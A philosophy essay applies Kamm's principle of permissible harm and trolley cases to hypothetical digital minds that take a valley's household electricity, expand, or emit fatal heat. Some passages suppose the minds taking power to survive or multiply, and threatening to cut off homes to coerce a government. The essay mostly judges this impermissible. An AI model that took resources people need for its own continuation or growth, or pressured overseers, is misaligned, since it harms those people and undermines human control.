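Woollard's account avoids this ambiguity because it relies on use and intention. If the town built the station for the homes, the power already belonged to the people in the relevant sense, and minds that take it do harm even before any of it reaches a house. If the station runs on an unclaimed river that nobody in the homes was using, the minds merely allow harm. On this account, hoping for the power gives people no claim to it. Someone might find that too harsh when what people hope for is their only means of survival, but the objection would then be that the minds owe them aid, not that the minds have harmed them.

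### Power that people cannot afford

In a market, nobody needs to take or assign the electricity. The power company sells to the highest bidder, the minds or their owners bid more, and the people can afford only 5 megawatts. This case is the hardest to classify as harming or not harming the people.

Without the minds, there would be less demand, so the price would fall and people could buy what they need without the minds providing anything. Kamm's test, taken at face value, therefore counts the minds as killers. On Woollard's account, they seem to do no harm, because the power belongs to the company until it is sold and the minds use nothing that belongs to the people. Woollard also notes that we do not usually say someone has done harm if it came about wholly through another person's independent will, and here the company decides for itself whom to supply.

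Kamm's remarks on competition do not settle whether using up resources counts as harming people. In her lectures she says that she may compete with someone to raise funds for a cause even if he loses his business, and she gives this as an example of a loss that one person may impose on another without his consent. But that loss is less serious than death. And in her reply to Pincione about taxes, she applies her principle to rich people who can buy less because the poor are buying more, which suggests that she thinks losses caused by price changes can fall under it.

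The size of the market creates a further difficulty. If one of the million minds stopped bidding, it would free only 100 watts, a tenth of what one person needs, and probably nobody would be saved. Each mind could therefore truthfully say that the ten would have died even if it had not bid, although together the minds use the power that would have kept the ten alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case from Frances Howard-Snyder in which this kind of excuse fails: an SS officer who tortures a man to death has killed him, even if a colleague would otherwise have done the same. But the officer clearly did something to his victim, whereas it is disputed whether a bidder does anything to the person it outbids.

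Computing already competes with households for electricity. The International Energy Agency puts data centres' consumption in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours, an average of about 55 gigawatts, or more than 500 times the valley's supply. Demand on that scale can raise household bills if utilities have to buy more expensive power, or if they build new stations and lines and charge all their customers for them. It can also lower bills where a network has spare capacity, because the fixed costs are spread over more sales. A rise in somebody's bill is evidence of crowding out only if the bill is higher than it would have been without the data centres, so the baseline matters to the economics as well as the ethics. No data centre today is known to host minds of the kind assumed here, so for now households are competing with the people and firms who buy computing.

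Digital minds could also compete for work, and Shulman and Bostrom fear that this would push wages down to the cost of running a mind. In the valley, if power were a mind's only cost, its wage would fall to the price of 100 watts. A person who had to accept the same wage could buy only a tenth of the electricity he needs. Nobody would have interfered with his body, skills or savings, but his labour would no longer earn him enough to live on. Shulman and Bostrom expect older digital minds to face the same danger when newer ones undercut them.

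In this case, too, the worker would still have his living if the digital minds did not exist, but on Woollard's account nobody has taken anything that belonged to him. He owned his labour but had no claim on an employer's willingness to buy it. If that is right, a whole population could lose its livelihood without anybody harming anyone. Kamm's principle would not apply, and people would have to rely on claims to aid. Shulman and Bostrom think redistribution would then be a matter of life and death, but that if the minds kept multiplying, their own claims on the same funds would be "effectively insatiable".

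That conclusion assumes the existing property rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hall thinks that constraints on ordinary harming rest on rights people have before any political order exists, while constraints on denying people resources do not. If so, the valley could change the verdict by changing its rules. It could reserve the first 10 megawatts for the homes, which would leave enough to run 950,000 minds. A mind that bought some of the reserved power would be taking what belonged to the people, even if it paid the same price to the same company. It is harder to say whether people have a moral claim to such a reserve before any law grants it. If they do, minds that price them out of it already harm them, because belonging in Woollard's sense does not depend on the law.

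## Harm caused by the minds' lives once they exist

In Expansion, the minds are already alive when they take the power and land that people need. Suppose 950,000 minds have been running on 95 megawatts while the homes have drawn their full 10 megawatts. The minds then divert 5 megawatts from the homes to run another 50,000 minds, and ten people die. The homes were using that power and their supplier meant it for them, so the minds harm the ten people, and Kamm's principle applies.

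Expansion looks like the best candidate for harm that comes from the greater good itself, because people die from what living minds do, and those minds' lives are the good that is supposed to justify the deaths. In Heat and Exhaust, by contrast, equipment kills people.

### From the rockslide to the power supply

The nearest of Kamm's cases is Lazy Susan II, in which the weight of five rescued people sets off a rockslide that kills someone. Kamm also permits saving five patients whose restored breathing stirs up deadly germs, so the permission covers harm caused by ongoing activities like breathing as well as harm caused by people's mere presence. Digital minds that use power as they live might seem to be in the same position as these patients.

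But the falling rocks don't benefit the five, who would live just as long if the hillside were solid. The minds take the homes' power in order to benefit from it. They could also choose not to take it, whereas nobody chooses for the rocks to fall. The minds cannot be slowed down, but that doesn't matter here because 950,000 of them can live at full speed on 95 megawatts.

The rescue would be closer to Expansion if the swivel table carried the five to a ledge where a man was living on a small store of food, and he starved because they ate it. He would have lived if the bystander had not rescued them. The bystander may still have been permitted to turn the table, but it doesn't follow that the five were permitted to eat the man's food.

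### Power used today and life lived tomorrow

A good life is spread over time, so it is hard to say whether a harm comes before or after it. Suppose each mind will live for ten good years, and the minds take the homes' power at the end of the first. The first year leads to the taking, so the deaths are downstream of that year. But the taking is also a means to whatever good the extra power supports in the other nine years. Eating is similar, since an animal can eat today only because it has lived until now, and eating keeps it alive until tomorrow.

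Kamm handles a simpler form of this problem in Lazy Susan II, where the first instant of safety sets off the rocks. She treats that instant as a component of the lives that follow. By the same reasoning, the minds' first year is a component of their ten-year lives, so someone who brought about all ten years could weigh them against a harm that the first year caused.

In another of Kamm's cases, five people lie under a heavy weight that is killing them. One normal breath would push the weight off, but it would then roll onto someone else and kill him. Kamm thinks they may breathe. The breath is a component of their lives, and they will die unless it moves the weight. So the principle doesn't forbid an act merely because the event that harms someone also makes the rest of a life possible.

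However, the weight was threatening the five, while the homes' electricity threatens nobody. Kamm relies on this difference when she compares pushing a threat away with setting off a bomb. Moving something can constitute people's being free of a threat only if that thing was threatening them, so diverting electricity from the homes is at best a cause of the minds' later good.

The appeal to components also depends on when the agent acts. Whoever turns the swivel table brings about the five people's entire future, including its first instant. The minds have already lived their first year, so they cannot count it among the benefits of taking the power. For them the good at stake lies wholly in the future, and in the case of the 50,000 new minds none of it exists until the power arrives. A creator who switched on the site a year earlier brought about the first year too. The same ten deaths can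 therefore be downstream of a component of the good he produced and upstream of all the good the minds now hope to produce.

### Sustaining a good and producing more of it

Kamm thinks it matters what a harm is needed for, as well as how it comes about. In Thomson's Loop Case, the side track loops back towards the five, so they survive only because the trolley hits the one man and stops. Kamm thinks the bystander may still turn the trolley, even though hitting the man is necessary to save the five, just as it is when someone topples a man off a bridge.

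Kamm sets aside any new threat that turning the trolley creates. She calls the remaining state, in which the five are free of every threat they faced independently of the bystander's act, the "structural equivalent" of the greater good. Woollard summarizes it as a state that would be the greater good if producing it did not have certain bad consequences. One such consequence is that the trolley comes round the loop. The turn causes the harm to the man whose body stops the trolley, and that harm sustains what the turn has already achieved.

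Kamm contrasts this with the Tractor Case, in which a deadly tractor is also heading for the five. If someone turns the trolley, it will gently push one man into the path of the tractor, which will kill him but be stopped by his body. The tractor was coming whether or not anyone turned the trolley, so if we set aside the further effects of turning it, the five are still about to die. The man's death would therefore have to produce their safety rather than sustain it. Kamm concludes that turning the trolley is impermissible.

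To be permissible, though, a harm that sustains a good must also result from the greater good working itself out. Kamm (2008), in *Responses to Commentators on Intricate Ethics*, corrects the philosopher Henry Richardson for reading her as if sustaining the good were enough. She therefore thinks that in the Loop Case nobody may give the trolley an extra push, beyond what gets it away from the five, to make sure it hits the man. The push would be a mere means to hitting him, as toppling him off a bridge would be.

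Kamm uses the Doctrine of Triple Effect to explain how a bystander can turn the trolley without intending to hit the man, even though he knows that turning it would be pointless if the man were not there to stop it. Brand-Ballard explains that the doctrine distinguishes doing something in order to bring about an effect from doing it because the effect will occur. The bystander turns the trolley because it will hit the man, but not in order to hit him. In Kamm's wartime example, bombers destroy a munitions plant and foresee that some children will die. The enemy would quickly rebuild the plant if the children's parents were not grieving, so the mission is worthwhile only because the children die. Kamm thinks the bombers need not intend the deaths, but that they must not do anything to cause them beyond what bombing the plant requires.

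In *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (2008), Matthew Liao doubts that this distinction applies to the Loop Case or that it has any moral significance. If he is right, the idea of a structural equivalent has to justify turning the trolley without the distinction.

Norcross agrees that one may turn the trolley in the Loop Case, but he thinks Kamm gets this result by counting threats in a convenient way. She treats being hit from the front and being hit from behind as separate problems, and he asks why being hit at different speeds should not count as separate problems too. He imagines a trolley heading for five people on a track with no branches. A very large person is about to cross the track and will get across safely if the trolley keeps its present speed. Someone could speed up the trolley so that it hits him and stops. The five would then no longer face the problem of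 being hit at the original speed, and the new problem of being hit at a higher speed would arise only from the attempt to help them. Speeding up the trolley also seems to produce a structural equivalent of the greater good, yet Norcross expects most nonconsequentialists to object to doing so.

Kamm replies that speeding up the trolley helps save the five only by causing it to hit the large person. She revises the case so that speed also helps in another way. Suppose that only a faster trolley would jump over the five, and that it would then hit someone beyond them, which would keep it from looping back. Going faster would now have a purpose of its own, even though the trolley would loop back toward the five if it hit nobody.

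I think this is a reasonable answer to the case as Norcross describes it. In the Loop Case, the trolley stops heading towards the five for a while, whereas a faster trolley never does. But the answer doesn't fully explain why a danger that arises from a rescue should count differently from one that was already there.

Norcross's other case challenges that difference. Turning a trolley away from five people will kill one man and cut off his unusually large head, which will roll down a slope. In an ordinary trolley case, the decapitation would not affect whether turning the trolley is permissible. But if a tractor is also heading for the five and the head will stop it, turning the trolley seems to become impermissible on Kamm's account, because the harm is then needed to make the five safe. Norcross thinks this amounts to permitting a decapitation only if it does no good.

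That overstates the objection. In the ordinary case, turning the trolley saves the five whatever happens to the man's head, but once the tractor is coming, it saves them only if his head stops the tractor. A defender of Kamm could say that this difference is what matters. But in the Loop Case, too, turning the trolley saves the five only if the man's body stops it, so the defender still has to explain why it matters so much whether the remaining danger comes from the tractor or the trolley. Norcross's case therefore casts real doubt on the Tractor Case, and on any use of the Tractor Case to condemn Expansion.

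The additional 50,000 minds fall on the producing side, because the existing minds are in no danger and the homes' power makes further lives possible rather than sustaining theirs. Expansion differs from the Tractor Case in that nobody's death helps the minds, which would get the same power if the homes were empty. Diverting the power is therefore more like using Foot's hospital gas than like taking organs. The principle forbids both, so this verdict doesn't depend on the Tractor Case alone.

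Electricity that the minds take to stay alive is harder to classify. Suppose their machines need more each year, and the original 95 megawatts will eventually not be enough. Keeping existing minds alive sounds like sustaining a good. Kamm's test depends on whether the danger existed independently of what the agent did. A mind needs no electricity until somebody creates it, so for its creator the danger of running short would always resemble the looping trolley. This makes the test far too easy to pass. Somebody could create minds with enormous needs, set those needs aside as new threats, and claim that depriving other people of electricity merely sustained a good he had already achieved.

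Kamm's idea was designed for people who are already in danger when someone comes to help. Setting aside a created mind's need for power would mean imagining a mind that runs on nothing. If the minds' lives always depended on the homes' power, it seems better to say that they had not yet secured the good of a long life, and that the power would help to produce it. If a storm instead destroys part of the minds' own supply, the danger is independent of their creation, as the tractor was independent of the trolley. A case would be a true counterpart of the Loop Case only if starting the site created the danger and the minds' ordinary lives drew off the homes' power without anyone taking a further step to divert it.

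### Early minds and later minds

Suppose the site starts with only ten minds, which take the homes' power and use it to run the other 999,990. Ten minds of ordinary moral status don't outweigh ten people, so the early minds' lives cannot by themselves justify the deaths. Could those lives still count as a component of the greater good, as the first instant of safety is a component of a long life?

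The cases differ because the first instant and the later years belong to the same people, while the early and later minds are separate individuals. Nozick defended side constraints by appealing to the separateness of people. It would be odd to accept that defense and then add up the good in a million separate minds' lives as if they were a single long life.

On the other hand, the trolley cases already combine the good of several people. If the swivel table carried the five to safety one at a time, and the weight of the first man to arrive set off the rocks, it would be hard to criticise the bystander just because the other four were not yet safe. So a benefit to one person can plausibly be part of a larger good that includes later benefits to others. But here the other four reach safety because the table keeps turning, and the rockslide does nothing to help them.

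Kamm makes a similar point about a case that Richardson discusses. Five people have escaped one threat, and their escape is a component of the greater good. Another component, their rescue from an organ disease, will come about only through harm to one person. It is not permissible to cause harm to produce the rest of a good just because part of it already exists.

The ten early minds might therefore count as a component of the greater good if the later minds came into existence by innocent means and the harm were only a side effect of the early minds' lives. They cannot count as one if the later minds will exist only because of power taken from the homes. Otherwise, an engineer could easily get around the ban on Scanning by making one mind from a volunteer and having that mind scan the ten unwilling people. A living mind would then cause their deaths, and that mind would be part of a good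 involving a million others. Anyone who thinks Scanning is wrong should reject this version too. All of this also assumes that minds not yet created can count towards the greater good, which is a further question.

### The creator of the minds

The creator's position is the most favourable. If he starts 950,000 minds on 95 megawatts, they can live good lives without taking anything from the homes, even if he expects them to take more power later. Kamm asks whether an act requires a harm to succeed, and the creator's act does not. If the minds' lives still lead to a loss, that loss results from a good he has already produced.

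But the minds' free choice comes between that good and the deaths. If it breaks the causal connection, the creator hasn't killed anyone, although he may have been reckless. If it doesn't, the question remains whether the choice is part of that good. Being able to choose how to live may be part of a good life, but that doesn't make every choice part of the good. A mind could live well without choosing to deprive its neighbours. Lazy Susan II gives little guidance here, because the five people's weight moves the rocks without their deciding anything.

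The creator should also take precautions if he can. A bystander who turns the swivel table is saving people who will otherwise die, and he may have no time to arrange food for everyone on the ledge. The creator faces no such emergency, and he could make sure before he starts that the minds have no access to the homes' supply. If he cannot ensure this, his claim that the deaths would result only from somebody else's later choice is less convincing.

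The creator certainly may not give the minds a drive to expand so that they will take the homes' power. This would be like giving the trolley an extra push, since the drive's purpose would be to bring about the taking. He also could not put all the blame on the minds. Kamm thinks, in a chapter of *Intricate Ethics*, that responsibility can move from one agent to another. *Responsibility, Permissibility, and Vicarious Agency* (McMahan, 2010) is a commentary on that chapter. But in Kamm's cases the blame passes from someone who acts on another's behalf to the person they act for. If the minds take power on the creator's behalf, this would move the blame towards the creator.

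### The minds themselves

The minds need not be impartial about their own survival. Kamm thinks a man may escape from a trolley to safe ground even if his being there makes rocks fall on five people. He may also breathe normally even if this moves a weight off him and onto five others. She allows him a personal prerogative, which is permission to give his own life more importance than an impartial observer would. So a small group of minds might be permitted to go on living even if this led to the deaths of a larger group of people.

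The prerogative doesn't cover every way of staying alive. Kamm thinks that five dying patients may not kill someone for his organs or release a gas that would cure them but kill a bystander. But a man standing between a trolley and five other people may duck or run away, because he has no duty to stay there as their shield. Suppose the minds had been voluntarily giving the homes 5 megawatts of their own supply. They could stop if they needed it to survive, just as the man may step aside. But taking power that belongs to the homes uses something that was never a threat to the minds, and it kills people who were not relying on the minds' help. The principle therefore seems to forbid the minds from taking this power, even to save themselves.

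Living minds have a weaker case when they take resources to create others. Kamm suggests that a friend or bodyguard might be permitted to do for a threatened person what that person may do for himself. But the 50,000 additional minds do not exist yet, so there is no threatened person to act for. On the most natural reading of Expansion, in which living minds take more resources to create more minds, they act impermissibly.

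### A government that allocates the power

A government should be impartial between the minds and the people, so it should consider how many would be saved and how many harmed, in a way that someone saving himself need not. Kamm thinks that an impartial bystander may move five people to safe ground even if rocks will then kill one other person, but may not move one person there if rocks will then kill five. Even to save the larger number, the bystander may not treat others improperly.

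If the government orders the power company to move 5 megawatts from the homes to the minds, its order deprives people of power before any of the new minds exist. The principle forbids this for the same reason that it forbids the minds from taking the power themselves. Licensing the original site is more like turning the swivel table, even if officials expect the minds to demand more later. But officials who can foresee the demand can usually refuse it, and the government can guard the power line and enforce the households' rights, whereas no one can stop the falling rocks in the table case. If the government lets the minds take the power, it fails to protect people it has a duty to protect, and the permissibility of the original licence does not excuse that failure.

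The minds might also threaten to cut off every home unless the government disconnects half of them. In a similar example by Bernard Williams, a captain is about to execute twenty captives and offers to free nineteen if a traveller, Jim, will shoot one. According to McMahan, Kamm thinks full responsibility for the killing passes to the captain, which makes Jim's act easier to justify. In her contrasting case, Jim learns from an infallible brain scanner that the captain would free the others if someone killed one, and he shoots one without receiving an offer. She thinks some of the responsibility stays with him. On this view, the government would have a better justification if the minds proposed the disconnections than if officials merely predicted how the minds would respond.

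McMahan finds this hard to believe. Jim would do the same thing for the same reason in both cases, and who will get the blame gives him no further reason for or against it. Kamm's view could even give Jim a reason to wait for an offer when waiting might make the captain less generous and lead to more deaths. McMahan's objection seems right for the government too. If disconnecting some homes is the only way to save people in the others, officials should consider how many they can save and what they would have to do to the rest. They shouldn't delay just so that the minds propose it first.

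McMahan also discusses a lawyer who evicts a poor tenant for a landlord. Kamm thinks the lawyer may act permissibly even if the landlord ought not to evict anyone. McMahan replies that a landlord who has no moral permission to evict the tenant cannot pass one on, although the lawyer's professional role may excuse him. By the same reasoning, an engineer's job might excuse him for diverting the homes' power on the minds' instructions, but the minds could not give him a permission they did not have.

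## Whether running the hardware constitutes the minds' good

In Heat, waste heat from the minds' machines kills ten people, and nobody takes anything from the homes. Whether Kamm's principle permits this depends on how the minds' welfare is related to the running of the machines. Their welfare may consist in the machines' running, as the five people's safety consists in the trolley's moving away. Or it may only be an effect of the running, as the patients' recovery is an effect of the hospital gas.

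### The trolley's movement and the five people's safety

When a man dies, his wife becomes a widow, even if she is on another continent and nothing travels from him to her. Given that they were married, her becoming a widow is nothing more than his death. Kamm thinks the trolley's moving away is related to the five people's safety in much the same way. Once the trolley is moving away, nothing else has to happen to them before they are safe. In the Gas Case, by contrast, the gas has to enter the patients' bodies and change them.

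The widow example works only because the two were married. In the trolley case, the corresponding condition is that nothing else threatens the five. If a tractor is also about to hit them, the trolley can move away just as before and they will still die. Woollard includes this condition when she says that a means is the flip side of a good if, in that context, for the good to obtain is nothing more than for the means to obtain.

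In her 2007 definition, which Norcross quotes, Kamm says that the trolley's moving away is "the same event" as the five people's becoming free of threats, and also that the trolley's being away constitutes their being free of them. These are different claims. A lump of bronze may constitute a statue, but many philosophers deny that they are the same thing, since only the lump could survive being melted down. The difference hardly matters for trolleys, but it might for minds, because some theories identify an experience with a physical process, while on others the process only realizes it.

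In the version of Lazy Susan that Kamm used in 2016, the turning table itself dislodges the rocks that kill a bystander. She thought turning the table satisfied the principle, because the five people's moving is an aspect of the table's moving. She also asked whether someone could bring a swivel table to the scene, put it under the five and turn it, but she gave no answer. This open case is the closest to Heat, because a data centre is also equipment that somebody has brought in.

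### Is the relation really noncausal?

Norcross objects that on some widely endorsed accounts of causation, turning the trolley simply causes the five to be saved. On one familiar account, an event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. The five would have died if the trolley had not turned, so its turning would count as a cause of their rescue, just as the gas is a cause of the patients' recovery. Norcross concludes that Kamm needs a particular kind of theory of causation.

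Some of the force of this objection comes from the phrase "turning the trolley". Kamm claims a noncausal relation only for the trolley's own movement, not for the bystander's throwing the switch. Philosophers who explain causation by what would have happened otherwise usually require cause and effect to be distinct events. Without that requirement, a husband's death would count as causing his wife's widowhood. If the trolley's moving away and the five people's becoming safe are a single event, then on this kind of account neither causes the other. So Kamm may not need an unusual theory of causation, but Norcross is right that her principle needs a view about which events are distinct.

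Norcross's other objection concerns the condition that there is no further threat. We agree that the five are safe only because we assume a physical set-up that guarantees their safety, in which the tracks don't curve back and trolleys don't jump between tracks. Norcross therefore imagines a transplant with a similar guarantee. A doctor presses a button, and a machine that nobody can stop removes the healthy man's organs and puts them into the five patients. Norcross asks why we shouldn't say that removing the organs here constitutes the patients' being free of organ failure, in which case the principle would permit the transplant.

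Kamm could still condemn the machine on other grounds. In her reply to her critics, she says that Norcross overlooks the difference between the causal processes that actually occur and those that an act requires. The machine requires the man's organs, whereas turning the trolley would save the five just as well if the side track were empty. But this difference doesn't explain why removing the organs fails to constitute the patients' safety, and it doesn't apply if we change the example slightly. Suppose a machine releases Foot's gas and the cure is certain. Nobody's death is required, so the principle would permit the gas if a guarantee were enough for constitution.

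A better reply is that a guaranteed result is still a further result. When the organs leave the man's body, the patients' own organs are still failing, and the machine has yet to operate on them. Norcross could answer that safety is always partly about the future, so patients who are certain to be cured are already safe. But they are safe only in the sense that a man standing in front of a trolley is safe if somebody is certain to pull him away. In both cases, the danger remains until something is done about it.

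This seems enough to distinguish the gas case from the trolley case. But anyone who relies on it cannot argue that running a computer constitutes a mind's welfare just because the welfare is certain to follow.

### Three theories of how minds are related to machines

According to the identity theory, which U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart defended in the 1950s, sensations are brain processes, just as lightning is an electrical discharge. The lightning and the discharge are the same thing, so neither causes the other. Early versions identified each kind of sensation with a kind of brain process, which suggests that a computer would have no sensations. Since the valley's minds are conscious by assumption, the example needs a looser version, in which each of their experiences is identical to some physical process in the hardware.

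On that version, the heat comes from the good itself. The good and the harm are then even more closely related than in the trolley case, but this doesn't quite settle whether Heat is permissible. The nearest case is now Cramped Quarters, where the recovering patients' own chests do the harm, and Kamm leaves that case undecided. So the identity theory makes Heat permissible only if it is permissible for a good to harm people directly, rather than by disturbing something that was already there.

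Functionalists define a mental state by its causes, its interactions with other states and the behaviour it leads to. Hilary Putnam compared mental states to the states of a machine running a program. On this view the computation realizes the experience. Given that the whole system has the right organization, the mind's having the experience is nothing more than the system's running in that way, which is the relation Woollard describes. The same burst of activity in one processor could belong to a mind or to a payroll program, depending on what the rest of the system is doing, just as the same movement of a trolley may or may not amount to a rescue, depending on the context. If functionalism is true, Heat therefore belongs with the ordinary trolley case.

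Kamm's principle can't require that the harm come from the same feature of the means that makes it constitute the good, because Kamm permits turning the trolley. The one man dies because the trolley stays heavy and fast after the turn, which does nothing for the five. They would have been just as safe if it had crumbled to dust as soon as it left the main track. Much as with the trolley's weight and speed after the turn, the heat may have nothing to do with what makes the computation an experience. A functionalist cares about the pattern of activity, and a more efficient chip could produce the same pattern with less heat. This alone doesn't stop the principle from permitting the harm the heat causes.

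The verdict is different for a dualist such as David Chalmers. He thinks that physical facts alone do not settle what anyone feels, and that further laws of nature connect physical systems with experiences. Because he thinks these laws depend on how a system is organized, he can accept that a suitable computer would be conscious. But its experiences would be something beyond its computations. If a mind's welfare is its experience, the computation would then produce welfare much as the gas produces recovery. However reliable the laws are, they provide only the sort of guarantee that Norcross's machine provides. The principle would therefore forbid the heat, as it forbids the hospital gas.

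A dualist might reply that these laws aren't causal, because they connect a computation with a simultaneous experience. Taken literally, Kamm's 2007 wording would cover this case, since it permits harm from means that are "noncausally" related to the greater good. But the trolley's movement is exempt because the five people's safety involves nothing more than that movement. Dualists think welfare involves something more than the computation, so it would be odd if the word "noncausally" were enough to extend the exemption to it.

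All these verdicts assume that a mind's welfare consists entirely of its experiences. On some other theories, getting what one wants is good in itself, so a mind that wants its friend to finish a proof is better off if the friend finishes it. Running the first mind's machine would then constitute only part of its welfare. This is less of a problem for the principle, which already allows harm from a means that constitutes part of the good.

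### Diverting the power, using it and giving off heat

Someone diverts electricity to the machines, the machines use it to compute, and the same energy leaves as heat. These three events are easy to confuse, but only the computing could be the minds' welfare. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat (Flanner, 2009, *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models*), so a site that draws 100 megawatts gives off about 100 megawatts of heat.

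In Shortage, diverting the power is usually what kills people. Suppose someone switches 5 megawatts from the homes to the site, but the machines store the power in batteries and never run. The ten people still die, though no mind has gained anything. The diversion is therefore a mere means on every theory of mind, even if the machines normally start computing a moment later. If the power belonged to the homes, so that diverting it harms people, the principle forbids the diversion.

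Shortage could also happen without anyone diverting power. Suppose the minds and the homes share a line, and the machines draw more current when the minds think harder. One evening the minds' ordinary lives push demand above 105 megawatts, and an automatic safety switch disconnects half the homes. The homes lose power because of the computing itself, so if the computing constitutes the minds' good, the deaths resemble those from the rockslide in Lazy Susan II. Whoever set the switch to disconnect the homes instead of the site may have done something wrong, but that would be a separate wrong.

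The table shows the verdicts that follow if welfare consists in experience, the people have a claim to the power they lose, and the minds' good is great enough to outweigh ten deaths.

| Theory of mind | How computing is related to welfare | Shortage: someone switches the homes' power to the site | Shortage: the running minds overload a shared line | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theory | They are the same process | Forbidden | May be permissible | Permissible only if a good may harm people directly |
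| Functionalism | Computing realizes welfare | Forbidden | May be permissible | May be permissible |
| Dualism with psychophysical laws | Computing lawfully produces welfare | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless the safety switch makes the harm indirect | Forbidden |

The entries for Heat apply only to the machinery that does the minds' computing. A data centre also has fans, pumps and power converters, which give off heat but aren't part of anyone's mind. Suppose that processors use 75 of the site's 100 megawatts and this other equipment uses 25, and that the people could have survived the heat from the processors alone. Then even a functionalist should say that the supporting equipment, which is a mere means, made the heat fatal. A permission for Heat would therefore not cover the whole building.

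A different defence of Heat is based on cooling. If the heat stayed inside the machines, it would destroy them and the minds. Pumps carry it outside, where it kills ten people. On this description, the heat is a threat to a million minds, and the pumps turn it towards ten people as a bystander turns the trolley. Moving the heat away constitutes the minds' being free of that threat, even if dualism is true.

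This may be a good defence for a passer-by who finds the machines overheating and has no other way to save the minds, but it is a poor one for the operator, who keeps producing the heat by running the machines. A hospital couldn't justify a treatment that gives off poison by pointing out that a fan blows the poison away from the patients and into the next ward. Kamm does let a driver turn a trolley that he started himself, but the driver didn't know when he set out that somebody would have to die. The operator has to justify producing the heat in the first place, so it still matters whether running the machines constitutes the minds' good.

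### Kamm's correction from the second Tractor Case

Kamm concedes, based on a second version of the Tractor Case, that the principle's wording is too strict. In the original, the turned trolley pushes a man into the tractor's path, and the tractor stops only if it hits him. In Tractor Case II, the trolley presses a switch that stops the tractor as the trolley turns away from the five. It then kills a man on the side track, and his death helps nobody.

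Kamm thinks turning the trolley is permissible in this second case. But until the trolley presses the switch, the tractor is still about to kill the five, so the trolley's moving away helps to cause their safety rather than constituting it or even its first instant. The principle as she had worded it therefore seems to forbid the turn. She notes that the problem may be common, since a rescue may have to deal with several threats by different means, of which all but one may be harmless. It can also arise for the swivel table, if something else is still about to kill the five when they move out of the trolley's way.

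Her correction keeps part of the original contrast. The trolley's moving away still constitutes the five people's freedom from something that would have prevented the greater good, so it isn't a mere means to that good. In Two-Trolleys, the second trolley never threatened the five, and sending it in remains impermissible. Kamm keeps a stricter test for cases in which the harm itself is needed to produce the good, where something that is already a component of the good should cause the harm.

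This helps the functionalist's case for Heat, because running the machines may not be enough to make a mind's life good. A mind might be conscious but in severe pain for the first minute after its machine starts, until a separate and harmless program relieves the pain. During that minute there is no good for the running machine to constitute. If the machine's heat kills someone then, the original wording seems to rule out starting it. Tractor Case II suggests that this is too strict, since a harmless means will deal with the remaining obstacle. The extension from the trolley to the machine isn't automatic, because turning the trolley removes a threat, whereas running the machine supplies part of what a good life needs. Still, it would be hard to require that running the machine secure a mind's welfare without help when Kamm no longer requires this of turning the trolley.

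The correction may seem to defend Heat on the dualist view as well. Being switched off would prevent the minds' future good, and the machines' running constitutes the minds' not being switched off. So the running constitutes freedom from something that would prevent the greater good, whichever theory of mind is true.

But that argument would also permit making the gas in Foot's case. A lack of gas would prevent the patients' recovery, and the presence of gas constitutes their not lacking it. The same reasoning applies to any means, since having it constitutes not lacking it. If the corrected principle is to forbid anything, the obstacle must be something like a trolley or a tractor that is going to harm people, not the lack of something they need. The correction therefore doesn't change the dualist verdict on Heat.

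### Does the valley have to solve the mind-body problem?

It seems strange that an official might have to choose between functionalism and dualism before deciding whether a site may run. On either theory, the minds are equally happy and the heat kills the same ten people. Norcross complains that Kamm's constraints rest on "shaky metaphysical foundations", and Heat looks like a good example of this.

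A defender of Kamm could point out, correctly, that the ethics of digital minds depends on the philosophy of mind anyway. If computers can't feel anything, the minds have no welfare to set against ten deaths. But whether the minds feel anything matters because it affects how much is at stake. It is still odd for permissibility to depend on whether their computations constitute their feelings or merely produce them, since that makes no difference to how anybody's life goes.

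A stronger reply is that these theories apply to people too. If dualism is true, human brains produce experiences but don't constitute them. Turning a trolley away from five people keeps their bodies working, and their bodies then produce their later experiences. A dualist who counts only experience as the greater good would have to say that the trolley's movement is a mere means to it. The same would hold for the swivel table. The principle would then forbid the two kinds of rescue that Kamm designed it to permit.

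She obviously doesn't intend this. In her cases the greater good is that five people stay alive, and she doesn't ask how being alive relates to what they feel. If that is a fair way to describe the good of people, it should be fair for digital minds too. For a digital mind, being alive presumably means running. On this reading, running the machines constitutes the minds' good even if dualism is true, and Heat belongs with the trolley case on all three theories.

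A digital mind has no body apart from the computer it runs on. It could perhaps move to another computer, but while it stays, its life takes place only there. One might object that the computer is more like a respirator than like a body, and that a hospital may not run a respirator whose fumes kill somebody in the next room. But a patient on a respirator has a body separate from the machine, and that body is what is alive.

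A more serious difficulty is that being alive isn't always a good. Few people would turn a trolley onto one healthy person to keep five others alive in a coma from which they will never wake. Life seems to matter largely because of what it makes possible, and a strict critic could say that the good doesn't begin until those things happen. Kamm is fairly strict about subsidies, where she counts only the money in poor people's hands as the greater good. Yet money is useful only for what it buys, so the critic could say that the good is really the food, or eating it. Kamm stops at money in one case and at survival in the other, without giving a rule for where to stop.

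This seems a bigger problem for the principle than its dependence on theories of mind. The dualist verdict on Heat depends on placing the good at the last possible step. If dualism is true, nobody who accepts Kamm's judgment about the trolley can place the good there for people. Someone who wants to keep that judgment whatever the truth about consciousness should probably judge Heat the same way. The remaining doubts about Heat are then the ones Kamm leaves open in her own cases, namely whether rescuers may bring in the equipment that does the harm and whether a good may harm people directly.

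### How much heat is there?

People now use about 20 terawatts of power, which is about 0.04 watts per square metre when spread over the Earth's 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, a page from the American atmospheric research consortium, gives 0.028 watts per square metre for 2005, or about 14 terawatts. That figure is lower partly because energy use has grown since then, and partly because it includes only coal, petroleum, gas and nuclear power, whose energy would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Sunlight and wind would have turned into heat anyway, so 0.04 slightly overestimates the heat that people add to the climate today.

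The 485 terawatt-hours that data centres used in 2025 come to about 0.0001 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, even if all of it counts as added heat. Skeptical Science's *Greenhouse warming 100 times greater than waste heat* puts the effect of greenhouse gases from human activity in the mid-2000s at 2.9 watts per square metre. The heat that today's computers give off therefore can't plausibly account for much global warming.

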